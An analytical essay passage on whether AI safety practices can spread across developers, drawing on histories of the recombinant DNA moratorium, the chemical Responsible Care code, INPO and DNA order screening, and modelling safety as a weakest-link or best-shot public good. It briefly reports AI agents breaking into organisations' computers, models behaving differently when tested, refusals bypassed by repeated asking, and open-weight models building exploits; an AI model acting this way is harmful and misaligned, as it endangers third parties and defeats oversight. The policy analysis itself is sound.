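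Anthropic has long answered such criticism with the argument it set out in "Core Views on AI Safety" in 2023, that powerful AI is likely to arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it. The company also argues that some of the most important safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that a developer at the frontier has more influence over laws and other companies. This has some support, because other developers did copy Anthropic's framework and lawmakers drew on it. But the argument would justify staying in the race at almost any level of risk, as long as competitors were worse, and Anthropic hasn't said what would change its mind.

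Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement. His signature is consistent with his institute's index, in which Anthropic ranks first but got only a D+ for its plans to keep control of what it is building.

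## How safety practices spread in other technical fields

People in other technical fields have also depended on one another's care for their safety. Molecular biologists halted their own riskiest experiments in 1974. Chemical companies wrote a safety code after the Bhopal disaster, American nuclear utilities began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident, and companies that make DNA to order began screening orders and customers. Nearly all the biologists and utilities took part. Many chemical companies signed their industry's code, but signing doesn't seem to have reduced pollution from their plants. The DNA companies that screen have most of the market but are a minority of the world's sellers.

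### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The scientists who made recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1973 researchers at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and Berg led the academy's committee.

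*Asilomar Conference* lists the committee's three recommendations: a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and an international meeting. The committee's letter appeared in *Science* in July 1974, and many scientists protested. The moratorium was still "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

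Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean that no one is known to have broken the moratorium. Full compliance is plausible, though, because few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, their leaders mostly knew each other, and anyone who cheated could hardly have published the result. Complying also delayed little research, since the moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted seven months, until 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

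The meeting led to the NIH guidelines of 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The practice then no longer depended on goodwill, because NIH paid for much of the country's biomedical research and made following the guidelines a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to review the experiments. Even researchers who thought the whole danger was imaginary had to comply, so the practice could spread beyond those who agreed with it.

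The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no money from NIH. Genentech, the first well-known biotechnology company, started in the same year as the guidelines, and neither it nor the big drug companies needed NIH's money. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none of them. NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily, and a few places, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in town. Most companies said they followed the rules, though nobody checked systematically. They had reason to comply, because they hired scientists who were used to the guidelines and because an accident would have revived the bills in Congress. The feared epidemic never came, and NIH soon began to relax the guidelines, which made complying easier over time.

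### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The public blamed the whole American chemical industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the best-known study of the industry's response, King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

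In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. All of the association's roughly 180 member companies had to adopt it. (Abroad the programme was often looser, and *Voluntary Codes* notes that many countries' associations did not make it a condition of membership.)

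The codes specified practices for companies to follow but not the results they had to achieve. A member had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose its own targets, and King and Lenox point out that it could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", since it could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

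In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox examined whether a code like this could work. Since 1987, large American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they have joined such a code. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release, then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. They counted a firm as having improved if its plants' average score fell from one year to the next.

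Firms that polluted more than the norm for their branch were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, which removed lasting differences between firms by checking whether a firm's own progress changed when it joined or left. The test showed no clear effect either way, but few firms had joined or left, so it could easily have missed one. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the code did harm, but more confident that it did no good.

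The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, but after 1990 progress sped up among firms outside the code, not among its members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the non-members. Because the industry's emissions were falling, any member could have pointed to the decline, and most people would have assumed that membership caused it.

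### What later studies of the code found

The main objection to these results is self-selection. A company may join because it has a pollution problem that is hard to fix, in which case its slow progress is weak evidence about the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger made this criticism in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and tried to get around the problem by using the fact that a firm joins as a whole, so pressure on one of its plants can bring in all the others. If local politics in New Jersey push Dow into the programme, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme should give a fairer estimate of the programme's effect, provided that cleaning up in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

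In the published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Their earlier version had found no change on average and, in some calculations, increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, so the exact figure depends a lot on the method. No version found the reduction that the code promised.

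The same two economists did find that the code reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave 0.66 accidents, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. The code may have worked better for accidents because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A code that mostly passes on good advice would then help where companies already wanted to improve.

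In response to the early criticism, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 every member also needed third-party certification. King and Lenox had hoped for this, but it doesn't seem to have been enough. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Perhaps the certifiers mostly confirmed that a company had a system for managing pollution, which it could have without polluting any less.

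### Nuclear inspectors from other plants

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident made the public afraid of every reactor in the country. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, though no law required them to.

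The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect each plant, and the teams include people who run other companies' reactors. Slides from a 2011 talk published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe the process. The utilities help write the standards, but INPO has the final say. Its reports are confidential. Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives gave it more authority. If a plant doesn't respond, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

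INPO's power comes partly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, and from the industry's collective insurer, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. Devanney, who argues for INPO's model over the regulator's, thinks insurance is the real source of INPO's power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors share the bill for a large accident at any one of them, so each owner in effect insures the others. By this account, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

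*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. A 1998 MIT study credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

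It is hard to know how much of this record is due to INPO. The regulator also became stricter after 1979, and operators gained decades of experience. Almost every utility joined at the same time, so there are no comparable non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this problem for programmes in concentrated industries generally. Utilities also have a financial reason to operate carefully. An INPO executive put the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so many of INPO's recommendations save them money.

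The full membership is now under strain. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed around much larger reactors. Meanwhile, the regulator was planning fewer inspections of its own, on the grounds that the industry had a strong safety culture. For four decades INPO had dealt with a nearly fixed group of utilities that all remembered the same accident. The newcomers don't share that history, and most have never run a reactor.

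### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA online by typing in the sequence they want. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, has an expert look at any match, and checks who the customer is.

People in the industry were the first to act on the danger. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) names Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, as one of the earliest companies to screen orders. In 2002, scientists in New York showed why screening mattered by building a working poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order 78 of the roughly 185,000 letters in the smallpox genome and had them delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but the story gave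 the industry an idea of how a real disaster would damage its reputation.

Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse and to make sure that any regulation was sensible. It ran on volunteers' time and faded away. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper standard, under which software would check orders against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, with no human expert reviewing the results. Critics said this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped it within months. That November both joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept review by human experts. This is a rare case of companies competing over a safety standard and ending up with the stricter one, though the cost of expert review has remained a problem as the price of DNA has fallen.

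The consortium's 36 members now have about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, but they are a much smaller share of the companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a map of more than 700 known providers, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Even if every member is on the map, the consortium makes up about 5% of it. Some of the others probably screen without advertising it, but few have been willing to talk. For *Screening State of Play*, researchers contacted 56 providers and other organisations. Only 18 gave substantial answers, and 14 of those were consortium members.

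The market share of careful companies is a poor measure of security, because a terrorist can choose to buy from a careless one, though it is a reasonable measure of how many ordinary customers deal with a careful company. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, therefore counts companies instead, and sets a goal that more than 80% of them screen both orders and customers by 2030.

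### Twenty-one years to a condition on grants

In December 2006 a US government advisory board recommended using research funding to spread DNA screening, much as NIH had done with recombinant DNA. Researchers with federal grants would have to buy from companies that screened. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 instead. A framework released in 2024 made screening a condition of funding, but in May 2025 the government ordered officials to replace it within 90 days. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

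NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST, a government standards institute, has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay barred for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

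The first stage of the 2024 framework applied only to sequences of at least 200 letters, so it would not have covered the 78 letters that the *Guardian*'s reporter ordered. The new threshold would cover them, but only if the customer had a federal grant. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* quotes an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to do so.

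Biologists found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could order many DNA fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. Both still thought screening was worthwhile.

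Major American DNA companies now want a law that covers the whole market. Without one, companies that screen have to compete on price with companies that don't. Bipartisan bills are before Congress, including one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling to American customers to screen, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) think that such a condition on access to the American market could spread screening abroad too.

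### What wide adoption seems to need

Bhopal and Three Mile Island each damaged the reputation of an entire industry. After Bhopal, the chemical industry adopted a code with no inspectors, while after Three Mile Island the nuclear industry set up inspectors who could get a plant shut down. The biologists stopped their experiments without any accident. An accident that affects a whole industry seems to bring its companies together, but what they then agree to depends on other things.

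Inspection is the most obvious difference between INPO and early Responsible Care, but the later certificates suggest that what inspectors look at also matters. INPO's teams watch people run a reactor and know the job well enough to see when something is wrong. A certifier who reads a company's procedures may never learn of such problems.

Penalties matter most when they come from someone the participant can't do without. NIH could withhold a laboratory's grant, and the nuclear insurer can raise a utility's premium. The chemical association could only expel a member, which would have ended that company's fees but left its plant running. Competition law also often forbids companies from punishing each other. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later summarised the research and also listed outside pressure and impartial checks among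 the features of programmes that work.

Safety practices also spread more easily when there are few participants, because a laggard is easy to spot and each member's behaviour visibly affects the rest. In a document held by the NRC, INPO said it had 27 members. A DNA consortium would need to recruit hundreds of companies in dozens of countries.

| | Recombinant DNA | Responsible Care | INPO | DNA screening | AI in December 2026 |
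|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared accident | None | Bhopal | Three Mile Island | None, only a newspaper's test | Break-ins by AI agents, far less harmful |
| Inspection | Local committees from 1976 | None at first, certificates from 2005 | Teams from other plants | NIST tests, being phased in | Some outside testing, mostly by invitation |
| Sanctions | Loss of grants | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | Pressure on boards, regulator can close plants | Loss of federal funding | Fines in the EU and California, none for breaking a pledge |
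| Control of funding or insurance | NIH grants | None | Collective insurer | Federal research grants | Mostly private investors, no comparable insurer |
| Few participants | Yes, at first | About 1,500 firms | Yes | More than 700 providers | Few at the frontier, many close behind |
| Adoption | Nearly all funded laboratories, firms uncertain | All members, but pollution fell no faster than at other firms | All utilities, few start-ups | Most sales, few providers | At least 13 frameworks of very uneven strength |

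Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting that of few participants, at least while the most capable systems cost a fortune to train. On inspection and sanctions, it is somewhere between Responsible Care and INPO. The companies' safety frameworks closely resemble the chemical codes because each company mostly sets its own thresholds and reports on its own progress. Even the yearly outside review that Anthropic has promised only checks whether the company followed its procedures, and this same focus on procedure may have made the chemical certificates so weak. However, AI companies can face fines in Europe and California, a sanction the chemical code never had.

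### Where the comparison with AI fails

American nuclear utilities hardly competed with each other. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices that a state regulator approved, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to avoid a shutdown. An AI company's customers, however, can quickly switch to a rival, and its methods are its main advantage. Its staff would make excellent inspectors of other labs because they would understand the methods they saw, but no other lab would want to let them in because they could take those methods back to their employer.

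Public money has also shifted away from the most advanced work. In the 1970s NIH funded many of the people doing the most advanced experiments, so it could attach safety conditions to their grants. A similar condition on AI research grants would apply to Ines, the hypothetical translation researcher, whose models are small, but not to nearly any of the companies that train frontier models. Insurers or large customers could in principle take NIH's place, as the bank did with Larkspur, but so far none has had comparable influence over the leading developers.

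People in the other fields had a clearer idea of what to look for. A DNA company can compare an order with the genome of smallpox. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns, and chemical plants have to measure what they release. There is no equally clear list of signs that an AI system will become dangerous, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. A company could therefore pass an honest inspection and still release a harmful system.

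An AI regulator also cannot rely on shutdown orders the way a nuclear regulator can. A reactor stays in one place and can be turned off, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer, its insurer and its government can no longer control the copies. DNA synthesis has a milder version of this problem with the benchtop machines that have already been sold.

Finally, the companies in AI change much faster than those in nuclear power. INPO kept every company as a member for decades partly because hardly any new ones arrived, and it is now struggling with a few dozen start-ups. Several of today's main AI developers did not exist in 2020. Rules that depend on companies knowing and watching each other would work only if a new set of companies agreed to them every few years.

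### How little four cases can prove

A sceptic could accept these histories and still reject the list of conditions, because the list comes from the same cases that seem to support it. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. INPO had all five, so we can't tell from its success which ones it needed. The cases are also famous, and people rarely write histories of safety codes that only a few companies signed and that were later forgotten.

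Some of the evidence even contradicts the list. The 1974 moratorium spread to everyone without an accident, inspectors or formal penalties, while third-party checks did not measurably reduce chemical emissions. Both results could be explained by the moratorium being short and the checks being superficial, but any list can be made to fit four cases by adding enough explanations.

Only Responsible Care had a large group of non-members for comparison, and King and Lenox warn that their study of thousands of plants covers a single case. Its result is still the most useful one for AI. It shows that an industry's big companies can adopt a safety code, sincerely or not, and reduce the harm that outsiders care about no faster than companies that never signed. The thirteen AI frameworks might be doing better, but finding out would take data like the chemical release figures, which the law required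 from members and non-members alike. The incident reports that California now requires come from a handful of very large developers. Nearly all of them already have a framework, so there would be almost no developers without one to compare them with.

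## When one company's safety work protects everyone

One careless supplier of made-to-order DNA can put everyone at risk, whereas a vaccine found by one laboratory can benefit everyone, however little the other laboratories did. AI safety work includes both kinds of problem. Careful leading labs may be enough if only the most capable system in the world can do the damage, but not if any system above a certain level can, because other developers reach that level within months.

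### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety. People all over the world benefit from a safe system, but its developer pays the whole cost, so companies have a reason to spend too little and rely on each other's spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive to prevent a harm is even weaker when the harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

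How serious this is depends on how the separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules, which Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates with the defences of a city:

- Sum: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the total work of all the builders.
- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.
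- Weakest link: the city has one wall of uneven height, and its safety depends on the lowest point.

Suppose a leading lab would spend $100 million a year on some protection if it were the only company involved, and Larkspur, the invented company with fourteen months of money left, would spend $5 million. In Varian's model, the two companies spend the following amounts if each decides for itself.

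| Rule | Leading lab spends | Larkspur spends | Protection everyone gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million's worth |
| Best shot | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million's worth |
| Weakest link | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million's worth |

In the first two rows, the lab has already bought more protection than Larkspur would have paid for, so Larkspur spends nothing. In the third, the lab's sixth million would buy no extra protection, because the gap is at Larkspur. The less interested company thus holds back the more interested one. (The two could also get stuck at some lower figure, but Varian thinks $5 million is the likely outcome because both prefer it.)

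Hirshleifer was more optimistic about weakest links. When everyone cares about the good roughly equally, a person who slacks reduces their own protection, so nobody can free-ride. He found that people undersupply weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods. They undersupply best-shot goods more than ordinary ones, because everyone can leave the work to somebody else (the volunteer's dilemma). Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link result explained why people are so unselfish in disasters, when the whole community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

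Judging by their safety grades, though, AI developers don't all care equally about safety. Their number is also growing, and Varian shows that adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable when the participants differ. If one developer in ten is careless, a random group of three has a 73% chance of containing no careless developer, while a random group of twenty has a 12% chance.

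### Which safety work follows which rule

| Safety work | Closest rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering and publishing an alignment method | Best shot | One good method can serve every developer that adopts it |
| Designing a test for dangerous abilities | Best shot | Other developers can run the same test |
| Fixing flaws in widely used software | Sum | Each fix closes one more way in |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Weakest link | A criminal can use whichever capable model answers |
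| Protecting models from theft | Weakest link | A thief can take the worst-protected model that is good enough |

Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem, but getting every developer to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the method protects people only from the models whose developers use it. Refusals and security follow the weakest-link rule only among models capable enough to be dangerous. If only one model can help design a pathogen, its developer's refusals are almost the whole defence, but once a second model can do it, the first developer's refusals protect people only as well as the second developer's do.

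The AI models with the weakest safeguards already do little to prevent their use in cyberattacks. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated network. CAISI found that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also allow help with writing attacks.

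### Nine developers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the leaders' care can achieve. Suppose nine developers each have a powerful AI system. Over some period, three careful leaders each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the other six each have a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of no disaster is 0.99³ × 0.9⁶, or about 52%.

We can now compare different ways the developers might improve, first assuming that any of the nine could cause the disaster and then assuming that only the three leaders have systems capable enough to cause it.

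| Developers' precautions | No disaster, if any of the nine could cause it | No disaster, if only the three leaders could |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 52% | 97% |
| Leaders cut their risk to zero | 53% | 100% |
| The other six cut theirs to 2% | 86% | 97% |
| All nine are at 1% | 91% | 97% |

Under the first assumption, perfect safety at the leading labs makes a difference of one or two percentage points, while merely decent safety everywhere else makes a difference of 34. Under the second, only improvements at the leading labs make a difference, however careless the other six are.

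The leaders' existing care helps under both assumptions. If they had been as careless as everyone else, with a 10% risk each, the chance of no disaster would have been 39% in the first column and 73% in the second. They can add little more in the first column because they have already removed most of their own risk.

This example doesn't exactly follow any of Hirshleifer's three rules, because every developer counts. Cornes (2007) treats the best shot and the weakest link as extremes and studies the cases between them, including "weaker-link" goods. Safety among the nine developers is a mild example of a weaker-link good. Removing one percentage point of risk helps almost as much at a careful developer as at a careless one, but the six careless developers have 60 points in total and the leaders have three. The first few points are probably also the easiest to remove, since a company that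 has never tested a model for dangerous abilities can start by doing so.

The 48% figure assumes that the systems fail independently, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) points out that AI agents built from the same components could have the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, anything that makes a careful developer's system fail also makes every careless developer's system fail, and the chance of a disaster is the largest single risk, 10%. That is lower than 48%, but it makes the example a pure weakest-link problem, in which the leaders' precautions add nothing until all six of the others improve.

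The calculation also depends on the careful companies being less dangerous. They have better precautions, but they also have the most capable systems and run them in the greatest numbers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were among those that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. If the figures were swapped, with the leaders at 10% and the other six at 1%, the chance of no disaster would be 69%, and perfect safety at the leaders would raise it to 94%.

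### The case that only the frontier matters

Serious arguments support the second column of the example. One is that few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

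| Developer | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A government that wanted to supervise everyone capable of building the next most powerful system would have only a few organizations to supervise.

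The other main argument is that a lead gives defenders time. New dangers appear first in the leading labs' models, which are closed at that stage, so the developer can monitor their use, ban users and withdraw a model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute calls the gap before open-weight models catch up "preparation time". Software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their own products before criminals have anything as good.

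Such preparation can make up for a lack of care by the followers. Suppose the six followers in the nine-developer example reach the dangerous level late, and defences built in the meantime stop four out of five of the disasters they would have caused. Each follower's risk falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of no disaster rises to 86%, the same as if all six had become careful. If the defences stop only half of those disasters, the chance of no disaster is 71%.

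Followers' models are still clearly worse at the hardest attacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

### How far behind the followers are

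The case against the idea that one company's safety work protects everyone starts with the size of closed models' lead over open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for every day from January to May 2026 and took the average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that each kind of model can complete. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, some of them unpublished. AISI's tests and an index that Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover cyberattacks.

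| What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months (best American one: 6 months) | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Cyberattacks, models released by June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
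| Cyberattacks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The shorter estimates are probably a little too short, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to published tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which may explain why CAISI's figure is among the highest. The leading labs also have unreleased models. But some followers keep their models closed and may be less far behind. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index as a Claude model released two months earlier.

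The gap between leaders and followers shows no clear trend. The gap on cyberattacks has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's average for general ability was three months up to October 2025 and has been four months since. Followers are roughly two to ten months behind, depending on the developer and the ability.

Concentration of computing power doesn't prevent this, because followers need much less of it than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a tenth of its speculative estimate of about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Followers can read published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, and train on a leading model's answers.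 They also have plenty of hardware available, since the three leading labs used only a little over a quarter of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were running at the end of 2025.

AI capabilities also spread beyond the followers' data centres to consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

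### Whether a few months are enough

A few months is enough time to fix a known software flaw, but not to build a vaccine factory. Even a software fix protects people only once it reaches them. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Working alone, the model turned them into attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have copied files from the computer of a user who opened the attacker's web page. The same approach failed against Chrome, though Bogaart and colleagues think a stronger model might succeed.

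When attacks become cheaper, defenders may have to do more. In Varian's model of attack and defence, a defender whose costs are low relative to what is at stake can do just enough to make the attacker give up. If attacking offers better value for money than defending, the defender has to defend itself as hard as it can, and the attacker keeps trying anyway. An attack that used to need a skilled team and now costs $1,000 could move many organisations from the first situation to the second.

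Defenders can use open-weight models as well. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying that such systems can fend off millions of attacks. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The incident is awkward for both sides of the argument about the frontier, because a leading lab's agents did the damage and a follower's open model helped contain it.

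The disagreement is about whether a system is dangerous because it is more capable than any other or because it is capable enough to do serious harm. A system that tries to escape human control is probably dangerous mainly for the first reason. It has to get past existing defences, and by the time a follower builds one, defenders will have had an equally capable system for months. This assumes that the leading labs can control their own systems, which is the part of the problem they are furthest from solving.

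Misuse mostly works in the second way. Kimi K3 is well below the frontier, yet in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack on the simulated company network, which had no active defenders. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself once someone has given it a way in. A better model elsewhere won't make such organisations much safer. For misuse, then, careful leaders delay the harm for a while, and the first column of the example is more accurate.

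### Why a follower would adopt a safety method

If the leaders can't protect everyone by being careful themselves, they might still do so by inventing safety methods that the others use. In the nine-developer example, a published method that cuts a follower's risk from 10% to 2% raises the chance of no disaster from 52% to 67% if three followers adopt it and to 86% if all six do, so the last three adopters add more than the first three.

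Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes close to being a best-shot public good. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly for safety reasons. Practically every chatbot developer now uses it or a method derived from it, because it makes chatbots much more useful. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) sensibly concludes that governments and others acting in the public interest should support alignment work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse, since companies have good reasons to pay for the rest.

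However, the methods that spread most easily have a drawback. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also make AI more capable. A lab that publishes one may help its followers catch up, which would shorten the lead meant to give defenders time.

Many other methods don't fit the followers' products. Monitoring, filters and bans don't work on copies that people have downloaded, and trained refusals are often easy to remove. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would suit open-weight models better, because the models would have less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. That may be feasible for pathogens, but it is much harder for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as good programming.

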